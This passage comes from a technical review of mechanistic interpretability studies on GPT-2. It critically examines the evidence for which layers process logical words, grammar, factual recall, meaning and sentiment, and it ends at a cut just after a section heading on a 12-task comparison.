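For "all", the researchers swapped the last word of rules like "All blue things are nice". This time the success rate stayed at about 40% or higher in every layer of every model, and it was constant in DeepSeek and Gemma. Chauhan and colleagues interpret this as the model returning to the rule in every layer.

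More simply, the contrast between "if" and "all" may come from the questions and not from two kinds of reasoning. GPT-2 has no attention heads after layer 11 to carry information from "nice" to the end of the prompt, where the model answers. An exchange at the output of layer 11 therefore cannot affect the answer, and a 40% success rate there must be how often the model gives the expected answer anyway. If the exchange never had any effect, the rate would be constant across all layers.

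Chauhan and colleagues also replaced the activations of one layer with those of another. In GPT-2 Small, the layers were hard to exchange with "if" prompts, especially the middle ones, and easier with "all" prompts. The researchers speculate that "if" is harder for the model. If they are right, the result reflects the difficulty of the prompts. It doesn't show that any particular layer handles conditionals.

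The study's most useful control is exchanging a subject, an adjective or a whole sentence in GPT-2 Small. These exchanges also work best in early layers and worse in later ones, though their effect never falls as low as that of exchanging "if". Most of the pattern therefore seems to come from how the model moves information out of any word. Chauhan and colleagues say they cannot distinguish general syntactic processing from reasoning, and they propose replacing "if" with "if and only if", which would change a rule's logic but not its content.

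### "Because" and "so"

*Assessing Discourse Relations in Language Generation from GPT-2* found in 2020 that the model had some grasp of connecting words, but a limited one, especially where the link takes some inference. In *Causal Interventions on Causal Paths*, Lee, Lum and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers of GPT-2 Small that process cause and effect. They first measured how much of each head's attention runs between the cause and the effect in sentences like "Alice went to the craft fair because she wants to buy handmade gifts". The heads with the largest share were mostly in the first two or three layers. Heads that attend to "because" or "so" were spread across more layers.

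This evidence is only observational, and heads in early layers might link any two halves of a sentence. The researchers wrote matching sentences with "and" or "while" in place of the causal word, which would be the right control, but they don't report a comparison of the two kinds.

In a second experiment, they did intervene on the model, using about 31,000 sentences from five templates. They swapped a place or an object so that the sentence no longer made sense, then patched activations between the two versions. The heads with the largest effects were L8H8, L10H0 and L11H2, all well after the first three layers. But the swap also changes which words go together. "Eat" and "sandwich" are associated even without a "because" between them, so these heads may respond to the association alone.

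In *Discursive Circuits*, Miao and Kan (2025) tested the effect of the connecting word in GPT-2 Medium by changing only that word. Their prompts offer two endings, such as "he goes to the canteen" and "the canteen is closed", and then begin "Bob is hungry so" or "Bob is hungry but". After extra training, the model chose the right ending about 80% of the time. Across 13 relations, including cause and result, patching around 200 connections in the model recovered about 90% of the full model's preference, while random sets of that size recovered almost nothing.

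They also tested the circuit that GPT-2 uses to pick the right name in sentences about two people, and it recovered about 50%, so much of the processing is not specific to connecting words. A circuit that merged those for "because" and "so" did at least as well as the separate circuits. Lower layers contributed more to features such as word meaning and which words refer to the same thing, while upper layers contributed more to the relation between the clauses.

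Of the studies in this section, this one has the best evidence that GPT-2 uses a logical word and not just the words around it. However, an ending like "the canteen is closed" may suit "but" whatever came before it, and the model could have learned this shortcut from the training examples. Removing "Bob is hungry" from the prompt would show how much the first clause matters.

### Is there a common depth?

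| Task | Model | Evidence | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogism: noticing the repeated term | Medium | Path patching | 5–7 | 0.22–0.30 |
| Syllogism: first suppression of the repeated term | Medium | Patching and logit lens | 11 | 0.48 |
| Syllogism: bringing the answer to the end | Medium | Patching | 14–18 | 0.61–0.78 |
| Negation: next word | Small | Patching and ablation | 4–6 | 0.36–0.55 |
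| Negation: sentiment | Small | Patching, scored by a probe | 11 | 1 |
| "If": using the end of the rule | Small, retrained | Exchanging activations | 0–5 | 0–0.45 |
| "Because", "so": linking the clauses | Small | Attention only | 0–2 | 0–0.18 |
| "Because", "so": nonsense versions | Small | Patching | 8–11 | 0.73–1 |

The depths run from the bottom of the model to the top. The closest to a common location is the range from about 0.35 to 0.55, just below and around the middle. The negation heads and L11H10 are in this range, and it is also where the end of an "if" rule stops mattering at its original position.

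All three results involve attention moving information from one word to another, as well as logic. When GPT-2 Small compares two years, the heads that carry the start year forward begin at a similar depth, 0.45, though that task involves neither negation nor deduction. Layer 10 of GPT-2 Medium, at 0.43, is in the same range, but so are layers 9, 11 and 12, and none of these experiments shows that layer 10 has a role its neighbours lack.

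## Where does GPT-2 process grammar?

GPT-2 is far better at grammar than at arithmetic or syllogisms, so researchers can study its grammar without training it further. The usual test is *BLiMP* (2019), a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, as in "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. GPT-2 scored 8 points below humans overall and matched or beat them on some kinds of grammar.

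Expectations about where GPT-2 processes grammar came largely from research on BERT, a slightly older language model. In BERT, probes recover surface features such as sentence length best in the lower layers, syntax in the middle, and meaning towards the top. The same order may not hold for GPT-2, because it predicts each word only from the text before it, while BERT learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides.

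### What probes can read at each layer

In *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models*, Oota, Gupta and Toneva (2022) looked for this order in GPT-2 Small. They trained probes for six properties and tested them on the transcript of a story of about 8,300 words. Two of the properties describe a sentence's parse tree, a diagram of how its words combine into phrases. Tree depth is the number of levels in the tree, and top constituents are its largest phrases. The table gives the probes' accuracies.

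| Property | Chance level | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 42.8% | 52.0% (layer 7) | 54.1% (layer 0) |
| Tree depth | 50.4% | 65.8% (layer 0) | 68.7% (layer 6) |
| Top constituents | 53.6% | 60.5% (layer 2) | 62.2% (layer 5) |
| Tense | 66.3% | 76.6% (layer 0) | 78.2% (layer 8) |
| Object number | 80.8% | 87.2% (layer 0) | 89.1% (layer 8) |
| Subject number | 83.2% | 83.6% (layer 0) | 90.6% (layer 10) |

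The best layers for each property come in the same order as in BERT, and Oota and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has a similar hierarchy. For five of the six properties, however, a probe on the best layer beats one on the worst by less than 3 points, which is weak evidence that different layers handle different properties.

Subject number (singular or plural) is the exception. Probe accuracy is barely above chance at layer 0 and rises by 7 points, more than half of that at layer 1. This test gives every word the label of its whole sentence, so the probe must predict the subject's number even from words like "the" or "quickly". It can do so only after attention has brought the information there from the subject, which can't happen for words that come before the subject.

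The order also depends on how researchers classify the properties. Oota and colleagues count tense and number as meaning, but both also determine the form of a verb. If tense and number count as grammar, grammatical properties are most readable at layers ranging from 5 to 10.

Other probes try to recover the whole parse tree. They learn a matrix $B$ that makes the distance between two words' vectors match the number of steps $d_{ij}$ between those words in the tree:

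$$\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2 \approx d_{ij}$$

In "The mother behind the cars approves", "mother" and "approves" are three words apart but only one step apart in the sentence's grammatical tree. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict these distances in 32 models, including GPT-2 Small and XL. In most models, the probes worked best on a layer in the first half. The GPT-2 results closely matched those of a 2022 study.

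The replication succeeded, but the models may not rely on what the probes find. Across the 32 models, the accuracy of these probes explained only about 5% of the variation in BLiMP scores, and the relationship was not statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether the probe had found the relevant link, such as the one between subject and verb, in some of the hardest BLiMP sets. The probe's success matched the model's on the same pair only 40% to 60% of the time.

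*Decoding Probing* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested from which layer of GPT-2 XL a classifier can tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one. It left out 26 of the BLiMP sets because a classifier could solve them from the words alone, ignoring their order. For the rest, it looked for the first layer to reach 99% of the best score. Syntax took about 14 layers (a relative depth of 0.28), word forms, including subject-verb agreement, took about 16 (0.32), and grammar that depends on meaning took about 20 (0.40).

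The classifier used the vector at the last token, after GPT-2 had processed the whole sentence, including any mistakes. The results therefore show how early in the layers an error becomes detectable, but not where GPT-2 determines which verb form should come next.

### Separating syntax from meaning by averaging

In *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021) tried to isolate everything syntactic in GPT-2 Small's activations, rather than probe for one property at a time. For each sentence, they generated ten others with the same structure, so "not very happy" could become "dimly so true". They replaced each word with a random one that had the same part of speech and grammatical role, corrected the results automatically, and kept the versions with the most similar parse trees.

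They then averaged the activations at GPT-2's ninth layer. If the activation for version $k$ is a shared syntactic part $s$ plus a part $z_k$ that depends on the particular words, the average is

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}(s + z_k) = s + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} z_k$$

Averaging ten independent versions typically shrinks the word-dependent parts to about a third of their original size ($1/\sqrt{10}$), so the average only approximates the part that doesn't depend on the words. The approximation seems to be good, because a linear model could still use the average to predict parts of speech and tree depth, but not how common a word was or what it meant.

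The ninth layer is layer 8 when counting from 0, at a relative depth of 0.73. Caucheteux and colleagues compared GPT-2 with brain scans of 345 people listening to stories, and chose this layer partly because earlier studies had found that it predicted such scans best. They could also extract a syntactic component from every other layer. The method shows that layer 8 contains both syntax and meaning and that averaging can separate them, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 processes syntax specifically in that layer.

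### Do attention heads follow grammatical links?

GPT-2 needs attention to connect a verb with a subject earlier in the sentence. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured how much of each head's attention in GPT-2 Small runs between words with a direct grammatical link:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum A_{ij}\,\text{dep}(i,j)}{\sum A_{ij}}$$

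Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention from word $i$ to word $j$, and $\text{dep}(i,j)$ is 1 if the two are linked and 0 otherwise. The sums cover 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and leave out attention to the first token, which heads seem to attend to by default when nothing else is relevant.

Alignment was highest in layers 2 to 4, at relative depths of only 0.18 to 0.36, although Vig and Belinkov describe the peak as in the middle layers. The peak may have little to do with grammar. The head with the highest alignment, L4H11, attends to the previous token regardless of what the sentence is about. Its alignment is 42%, which is also how often adjacent tokens in these sentences have a direct link.

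Links become rarer with distance, falling to 7% at five tokens and 2% at ten. Any head that attends to nearby words will therefore appear to follow grammar, and attention covers the shortest distances in layers 2 to 4.

A head in the last layer, L11H10, looks more useful for choosing a verb. It attends from the end of a noun phrase back to its main noun, for instance from "Germany" to "prospects" in "prospects of Anglo-American assistance in another war with Germany". That noun determines whether the verb should be "was" or "were". Vig and Belinkov observed the head's attention but did not test whether removing the head changes the verb.

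### Choosing a verb after a distracting noun

In "The mother behind the cars", the subject is singular but the nearest noun is plural. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would continue with "approve" instead of "approves". Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, used prompts like this to test all four sizes of GPT-2, as well as DistilGPT-2. They changed only the subject, to "The mothers behind the cars", and measured the change in a ratio:

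$$y = \frac{P(\text{approve})}{P(\text{approves})}, \qquad \text{total effect} = \frac{y_{\text{mothers}}}{y_{\text{mother}}} - 1$$

Suppose $y$ is 0.25 for "mother" and 5 for "mothers". The total effect is then 5/0.25 − 1 = 19. If the model's prediction depended only on "cars", the effect would be near zero.

When the subject came directly before the verb, the average effect was between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on the model. Putting a phrase like "behind the cars" between them lowered the effect, but putting an adverb there raised it, perhaps because adverbs signal that a verb is coming. The type of words in between therefore matters more than their number. Larger models did not have consistently larger effects.

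To find the layers involved, Finlayson and colleagues kept the original prompt and replaced the value of one neuron at a time with its value for "mothers". A "neuron" here is one number in a vector as wide as the residual stream, which has 1,024 numbers in GPT-2 Medium. If the replacement moves $y$ from 0.25 to 0.30, a 20% increase, the neuron's indirect effect is 0.2. They then averaged the indirect effects of the strongest 5% of neurons in each layer.

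When the subject and verb were adjacent, the effects grew all the way to the top of the model. When anything separated them, even one adverb, the effects peaked at the very bottom and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to 0 at the top. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as evidence of two mechanisms, one for adjacent subjects and verbs and one for separated ones.

One mechanism could produce both patterns if the changed neurons are at the subject's position. When the subject is the last word of the prompt, GPT-2 predicts the verb at that same position, so a change there can affect the answer even in the last layer. When another word follows the subject, changes at the subject's position no longer affect the answer past some layer, as with the ends of "if" rules. If so, the second peak shows that later positions still use the subject's number in the upper-middle layers.

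In *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, Africa (2025) tried to find the individual attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses to conjugate verbs. Head 7 in layer 11 had the largest effect on the verb, and two of the three heads with the next largest effects were also in layer 11. A circuit of 12 heads across seven layers chose the right verb 65% of the time, compared with 70% for the full model.

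But every prompt in that test had a single person as its subject, such as "Alice", so the right answer was "walks" rather than "walk". A circuit that always favoured "walks" would score 100%. The plural prompts, such as "Alice and Bob", are a better test of agreement. On those, even an expanded circuit of 23 heads was right only 53% of the time, little better than guessing, while the full model was right 88% of the time. When the prompts combined several complications, such as negation and irregular verbs, the circuit grew to 125 of the model's 144 heads but reached only 80%, against 100% for the full model.

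The prompts also contained no distracting nouns, and the subject was often the first token. Heads that attend to the first token by default would then appear to find the subject, a possibility Africa acknowledges. The search covered only attention heads, so it can't show what the MLPs contribute.

The MLPs may well contribute a lot. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of seven models, including GPT-2 XL, on the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences of BLiMP. For agreement, the outputs that differed most came mainly from MLPs. Those for subject-verb agreement clustered in the final layers, while those for several other kinds of grammar clustered in the first layers. Few were in the middle layers, contrary to what findings on BERT would suggest.

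Kryvosheieva and colleagues also set the most responsive 1% of units to zero, which lowered GPT-2 XL's accuracy by about 4 points on average. This is some evidence that the model uses these units. But they chose the units from the residual stream and mapped the layers in a separate search of attention and MLP outputs, so the ablation doesn't directly test the map. Like He and colleagues, they recorded activations at the end of complete sentences, after the verb.

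### Why grammar can be readable early and take effect late

The probes that recover parse trees do best in the first half of most models, while the interventions on verbs point to later layers. Both can be right. For "The mother behind the cars", GPT-2 probably works roughly as follows:

1. At "mother", the vector carries the information that the noun is singular from the lowest layers on.
2. Attention heads copy this information to "cars", the position where the model predicts the verb.
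3. Later components turn it into a preference for "approves" over "approve".

After the second step, a probe at "cars" can read the subject's number, but the verb may be no closer to being right. If $s$ is the part of the residual stream that represents "singular subject", its direct contribution to the choice, up to the final rescaling, is

$$s \cdot \big(W_U[\text{approves}] - W_U[\text{approve}]\big)$$

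This product can be zero even if a probe can decode $s$ perfectly. Through the output matrix, $s$ would then have the same direct effect on the scores of both verb forms, and only a later component that responds to $s$ could favour one of them. Changing $s$ in a middle layer could still change the verb by changing that component's input.

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, used activation patching to find similar steps in newer models. One pair of prompts was "The man knows who the teacher liked" and "The man knows that the teacher liked". The first can end there, but the second needs an object, such as "her". In the 16-layer Pythia 1B, the early layers process "who". A few attention heads in layers 7 and 9 (relative depths 0.47 and 0.60) then carry the information to the last word, and later MLPs produce the output.

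The same heads were important for seven kinds of sentence with this type of gap, including questions and relative clauses. Words like "any", which need a context such as a negation or a question, had no such shared mechanism. The location of a grammatical process may therefore depend on the rule, although none of these models was GPT-2.

Kumon and Yanaka also amplified the components they had found, and the models became better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. This result supports amplification more strongly than a rise in the probability of one target token would, because the models had to prefer the right sentence to a wrong one.

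### Is layer 22 a syntax layer for code?

Akhtar and colleagues assigned code syntax to layer 22 of GPT-2 Medium, which is far above the layers where parse-tree probes do best. Layer 22 plausibly influences which token the model outputs, but that would be true for English as well as for code.

Their explanation also combines surface patterns with syntax, which research on BERT treats separately. They describe code completion as matching surface patterns, but syntax concerns structure, such as which closing bracket belongs to which opening one. A model can correctly continue the opening of a Fibonacci function just because its training data contained many similar functions.

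A test of syntax could follow the example of "mother" and "mothers". The next bracket to close is square after `f(a[0` and round after `f[a(0`. If amplifying layer 22 raises the logits of both closing brackets equally, it only makes the model more likely to close a bracket. If it raises the matching bracket's logit more in both prompts, the layer's output depends on the structure of the code, and "syntactic" would be a reasonable label.

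## Where does GPT-2 process meaning, facts and sentiment?

"Meaning" is the broadest label researchers have given to GPT-2's layers. It can refer to what a word stands for, who did what to whom, a fact about a named thing, or whether a review is favourable. Akhtar and colleagues placed "abstract meaning" at layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium based on results from poetry and film reviews, so their evidence is mainly about sentiment. Other researchers have studied the other kinds of meaning using different methods and sizes of GPT-2, and have not located them all at a single depth.

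### Word meaning and concepts

A single neuron or attention head often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to label. Sparse autoencoders are a way around this problem. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that takes an activation vector $z$ from the language model and rebuilds it as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$z \approx b + \sum_i f_i(z)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(z) \ge 0$$

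Researchers call each direction $d_i$ a feature. The number $f_i(z)$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant. They train the autoencoder to rebuild $z$ accurately while keeping most $f_i$ at zero. They then read the passages that activate a feature and give the feature a label, such as "the current sentence is a question".

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one autoencoder for the attention output of each layer in GPT-2 Small. On average, between 3 and 21 features are active at a time, depending on the layer. The autoencoders work on the outputs of all 12 heads side by side, so each feature has a slice for each head, and the size of the slice indicates how much that head contributes. For each of the model's 144 heads, the researchers read the ten features most closely tied to it:

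| Layers | Relative depth | Typical features |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0–0.27 | Single tokens and pairs of tokens, some specific verbs, fragments of names |
| 4–9 | 0.36–0.82 | Groups of related verbs, then phrases about reasoning, time and distance |
| 10 | 0.91 | Complex concepts, such as statements about what might have happened |
| 11 | 1 | Mostly grammatical adjustments and the second half of common word pairs |

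The features become more abstract up to about layers 9 and 10, then less abstract. This makes sense because the model has to predict a specific token, and the last layer may be choosing between forms of a word whose meaning earlier layers have already determined.

The inventory is observational and depends on human judgement about what a feature means and how abstract it is. When the researchers checked 30 random features per layer, they could interpret 80% on average, but only 60% in layer 8 and 63% in layer 11. The inventory also covers only attention, so it leaves out whatever the MLPs contribute to word meaning.

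Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of heads do at least two different things, because all ten features were closely related in only 14 of the 144. L10H2, for example, copies digits from earlier in a text and also completes web addresses. Ablating it did more damage on each task than ablating any other head in layer 10. A layer has 12 heads, so it is even less likely to have a single function.

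The same study gives a good example of testing a label. To complete sentences like "When Anna and Tom met, Tom handed a book to" correctly, GPT-2 Small needs to detect that Tom's name is repeated. Earlier work had found that some heads pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name. The features suggested that this signal was narrower and only encoded whether the name first came before or after the word "and". Kissane and colleagues therefore patched in attention outputs from prompts with other names and extra filler text, but with the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its preference for the right name, compared with 43% when they changed only "and" to "alongside".

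### Who did what to whom

In "The dog took a long walk in the park", the dog is the Agent (the one who acts) and the park is the Location. Linguists call these semantic roles. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) tested whether GPT-2 needs certain neurons for particular roles. They left GPT-2's weights unchanged and trained a small output layer to pick out the words in the sentence that answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" They scored the answers with F1, which measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct one.

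To choose neurons, they looked for the main patterns of variation in the MLP activations, kept those that separated the roles, and took the neurons that contributed most to each. They then removed the neurons in one of two ways. In small models of their own, they set the neurons' weights to zero and trained the model on the task afterwards, which tests whether it needs those neurons to *learn* the role. In GPT-2, they trained the output layer first, removed the neurons and did no more training. This tests whether the model needs them to *use* what it already represents. They also removed random neurons from GPT-2 as a control:

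| Model | Role | Change in F1, selected neurons | Change in F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Agent | −9.4 ± 2.1% | +0.1 ± 0.8% |
| GPT-2 Small | Time | −0.5 ± 0.7% | 0.0 ± 0.5% |
| GPT-2 Medium | Agent | −0.8 ± 0.7% | 0.0 ± 0.5% |
| GPT-2 Medium | Time | −3.9 ± 1.6% | +0.4 ± 0.6% |

Each figure gives the average and spread over five random seeds. As in the sentiment test at layer 21, the seeds do not change GPT-2's weights, so the small spread shows only that the result does not depend on one lucky output layer.

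In GPT-2 Small, the Agent neurons are clearly necessary for questions about Agents. The random control makes it unlikely that removing any few neurons would have done the same damage. The selection method favours neurons whose activations vary a lot, and those of random neurons probably vary less, but the Time neurons were selected the same way and removing them did almost nothing. GPT-2 Medium also has neurons that respond to Agents, but it hardly needs them.

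Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that larger models spread information about roles more widely. In a further test, they removed each attention block and each MLP in turn and measured the effect on questions about Agents. About 11 of the 24 blocks in GPT-2 Small accounted for 80% of the total effect, as did about 21 of the 48 in GPT-2 Medium, so neither model handles Agents in a single layer. Role information is easiest to extract with a probe at layer 11 in Small and layer 17 in Medium (relative depths of 1 and 0.74), but this doesn't show that the models process roles there.

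An "Agent neuron" might also respond to something that usually goes with being an Agent, such as being a person or animal, or coming before the verb. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) compares pairs of sentences that share their roles with pairs in which the roles are reversed. This helps because "The dog bit the child" and "The child bit the dog" contain the same words, so a neuron that only detects people, or dogs, can't tell them apart.

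### Recalling a fact

The most detailed evidence about facts comes from GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Meng and colleagues gave it 1,000 prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the answer is "Seattle". Adding noise to the subject's embeddings lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, to about 8.5%. The researchers then restored one residual-stream vector at a time. As expected, restoring vectors in the last layers at the end of the prompt had a large effect, because the model makes its prediction there. Restoring vectors at the last token of the subject also had a large effect, raising the probability by 8.7 points at layer 15.

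Next, they tried to separate the effects of the MLPs from those of attention. Restoring the output of one MLP or one attention block had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. For MLPs at the subject's last token, the best window was centred on layer 17 and recovered 6.6 points. For attention at the end of the prompt, the best window was centred on layer 32. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall what the model has learned about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies it to the end of the prompt.

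"Layer 17" here stands for layers 13 to 22. The researchers did not think any one of these layers was special, and conjectured that any MLP in the middle range could store any fact. Their result is therefore evidence that a region of the model stores facts and, if anything, counts against assigning facts to a single layer.

Later work made even the region less certain. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) repeated the experiment but, instead of adding noise, replaced the subject with another one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". The clear peak around layer 16 mostly disappeared. Depending on the window size, the peak with noise was two to five times as high as the peak with a replaced subject. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing because it creates embeddings that never occurred in training,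 but they do not claim that the results with noise are illusory.

They also found that the windows exaggerate the peak. Restoring several MLPs together raised the peak to between 1.4 and 1.75 times the sum of their separate effects. This could mean that the layers cooperate, or that restoring a whole block of layers keeps corrupted information out, which restoring one layer can't do. Either way, the height of the peak can't be attributed to any single layer.

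The importance of the last subject token, which seemed to be the firmest part of the original finding, also depends on the choice of score. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject and measured probability, its last token had 4.3 times the total effect of its middle tokens. The ratio was only 1.2 when they measured the logit difference, the score that most circuit researchers prefer.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, asked a different question: when does the information travel? They took 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and stopped the last position from attending to chosen earlier words, in nine neighbouring layers at a time. Their account has three steps, illustrated here with "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple":

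1. At the last token of "Beats Music", MLPs in the early layers add many associations with the subject.
2. Information from the other words, "is owned by", reaches the end of the prompt. Blocking it lowers the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%.
3. In the middle and upper layers, attention heads pick out the attribute that fits and bring it to the end. Blocking attention to the subject here lowers the probability by up to 60%.

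Part of the evidence for the first step comes from the logit lens. At layer 40, the top tokens at the end of "Iron Man" include "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". Geva and colleagues counted how many of the top 50 tokens, excluding common words, also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with about 4% for the average of the subject's token embeddings. So GPT-2 XL appears to gather many facts about the subject before it identifies the one relevant to the prompt.

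This revises the earlier account. The lower MLPs matter more than a peak in the middle layers suggests, and attention does more than copy, since many of the heads that extract the answer store links between subjects and attributes in their own weights. Attention heads extracted the answer in about 70% of predictions. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examines whether such findings help researchers edit a fact.

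### Facts and memorised phrases

A prompt that looks like a test of knowledge may only test whether GPT-2 has seen a phrase many times. Causal tracing on about 40 prompts in GPT-2 XL gives different depths for the two. The table shows roughly where the important information moves from an earlier word to the end of the prompt:

| Type of prompt | Example | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
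| Memorised string | ".co." followed by "uk" | 7–13 | 0.15–0.28 |
| Familiar English phrase | "From Wikipedia, the free" followed by "encyclopedia" | 15–22 | 0.32–0.47 |
| Fact | "The capital city of Wales is called" followed by "Cardiff" | 25–35 | 0.53–0.74 |

The range for facts includes layer 32, where Meng and colleagues found the largest effect of attention. The memorised prompts are easier than the factual ones, and GPT-2 XL is usually more confident about them. The difference between the two types therefore may not mean that the model needs more layers to build up information about Wales than to continue a fixed string. The tracing also used strong noise, so it is open to Zhang and Nanda's objection. With so few prompts, the order of the three types is more believable than the exact layers.

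### Sentiment

Hatua patched all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small to find out how it gets from the sentiment of a word to the sentiment of a sentence. Hatua measured sentiment with a final-layer probe that was 95% accurate on sentences it had not been trained on.

In the first experiments, Hatua replaced a single positive word with a negative one and patched activations at that word's position. The effect was strongest at layer 0 and stayed high through layer 3. It was larger at the sentiment word than at other positions, and in these early layers it varied little between sentences (the measure of variation averaged 0.038, compared with 0.356 in the layers above). Hatua concludes that layers 0 to 3 detect whether a word is positive or negative.

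Much of this pattern would probably appear for any kind of word. Swapping the vector at "wonderful" just after layer 0 is almost the same as swapping the word itself, and the swap loses its effect once attention has copied the information to other positions. Chauhan and colleagues found a similar decline when they exchanged subjects and adjectives in logic puzzles. The comparison of positions is also partly fixed in advance, because GPT-2 processes text from left to right. The activations before the changed word are identical in both sentences, so patching them has no effect. A control that swapped "red" for "blue", scored by a probe for colour, would show whether the pattern in layers 0 to 3 is specific to sentiment.

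The second set of experiments used 8,000 pairs of sentences to test three hypotheses about context, such as negation, sarcasm and words like "extremely":

| Hypothesis | How Hatua measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Context has its largest effect in the middle layers, 4 to 8 | The layer with the largest patching effect for each kind of context | No kind peaked in layers 4 to 7 |
| Each kind of context has its own pattern of layers | The three layers with the largest effects for each kind | Layers 9, 10 and 11 for 13 of 15 kinds |
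| The effects spread across many layers | The effects of all kinds added together for each layer | 15% in layers 0–3, 39% in layers 4–7, 46% in layers 8–11 |

Hatua considers all three hypotheses false and concludes that GPT-2 Small handles most kinds of context together in its late layers. The third verdict is the least clear. An even spread of effects would put 33% in each group of four layers, so the result is a gradual rise rather than a concentration. The paper also states this hypothesis inconsistently, predicting in one place that the effects would spread out and in another that they would concentrate.

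The first two results conflict. According to the paper, eight kinds of context peak at layer 11 and seven peak at layers 0 to 2. But if layers 9, 10 and 11 are the top three for 13 of the 15 kinds, at most two can peak anywhere else. One kind, sentences about what would have happened rather than what did, appears in both the early and late lists. Counting it once gives 14 kinds, the number in the paper's description of the data.

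The split between early word detection and late context has a further problem. One of the "contexts" replaces a strongly positive word, such as "incredible", with a strongly negative one, such as "abysmal". The experiments on single words make the same kind of change, but their effect was largest at layer 0, while here it is largest at layer 11. Since the change is the same, the difference more likely comes from how the patches were placed or scored. For example, patches at the changed word would tend to have the largest effect in early layers, and patches at the position the probe uses would tend to have it in late layers.

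Only one kind of context, the subject of the sentence, had a clearly different pattern, with layers 2, 3 and 4 ranked highest. A typical pair changes "horror movie" to "romantic comedy" before "was haunting", on the assumption that "haunting" is praise for a horror film. But the words "horror" and "romantic" have their own sentiment, opposite to the sentiment assumed for the whole sentence, so this result may come from the genre words rather than from a change in the meaning of "haunting".

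### The same meaning in a different form

If a feature or neuron represents a meaning, it should respond when the same meaning appears in other words. *Untangling an AI model's semantic associations* looked for "specialist" features in the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, using 70 short texts in seven categories. A feature's score was the number of texts in a category that activated it strongly, minus the number outside the category that did:

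$$\text{specialist score} = n_{\text{in}} - n_{\text{out}}$$

Every category had a specialist in all four layers tested (6, 8, 10 and 11), but the tokens that activated them were simpler than the category names suggest. The mathematics specialist responded mainly to symbols such as "+", "=" and "/". The Python code specialist responded to closing brackets followed by a colon and to keywords such as "for" and "if".

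A follow-up experiment tested this with texts that have the same content in different forms, such as "2 + 2", "two plus two" and "the sum of two and two". At layer 11, the leading specialist was feature 7029 for sums in symbols and feature 4163 for both kinds of sums in words. Across all topics, the overlap between the top five specialists for two forms of the same topic averaged 0.13, where 1 means identical sets and 0 means nothing in common. One shared feature out of five gives 0.11, so two forms typically had about one specialist in common. The scoring did not force this result, because it left other forms of the same topic out of the comparison and so did not penalize a feature for responding to all three.

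Over all 24,576 features, however, the average similarity between two forms of the same topic was 0.50, compared with 0.14 for different topics. Information about the topic is therefore present at layer 11, but it is spread over many features rather than carried by the few that stand out most. This doesn't show that these features represent meaning, because a model could group "two plus two" with "eight minus three" simply because both contain number words. GPT-2 Small also got none of the sampled sums right. It continued "2+2" with more "+2"s and "4+5" with "+6+7+8", so there is no evidence that any of these features works out an answer.

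These results matter for any neuron labeled according to the text that activates it, including the arithmetic neurons of Akhtar and colleagues. One simple check is to rewrite "47 + 83 =" as "forty-seven plus eighty-three is". Neurons that respond only to the first version are better described as symbol neurons. Those that respond to both would still need to be tested on "forty-seven people and eighty-three dogs", which has the numbers but no sum. A neuron for positive sentiment should respond less to "not wonderful" than to "wonderful". If it responds equally to both, it detects a word that is common in good reviews.

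## Do different tasks use different layers, or mostly the same ones?

Most of the studies so far examined one kind of task, each with its own method, score and size of GPT-2. If negation seems to peak in one layer and sentiment in another, the difference may come from the tasks or only from the methods. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by applying one method to 12 tasks in GPT-2 Small.

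Two of the tasks involve comparing numbers (years and prices), three involve matching a verb to its subject, and two involve naming a country from its capital or a famous citizen. The others involve naming a person's profession, naming an object's colour, choosing "he" or "she" (two tasks), and completing sentences like "When Anna and Tom met, Tom handed a book to" with the right name. None involves addition, formal logic or code, so the results can't directly test the map that puts arithmetic at layer 8 and logic at layer 10 of GPT-2 Medium.

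### How the 12-task comparison works

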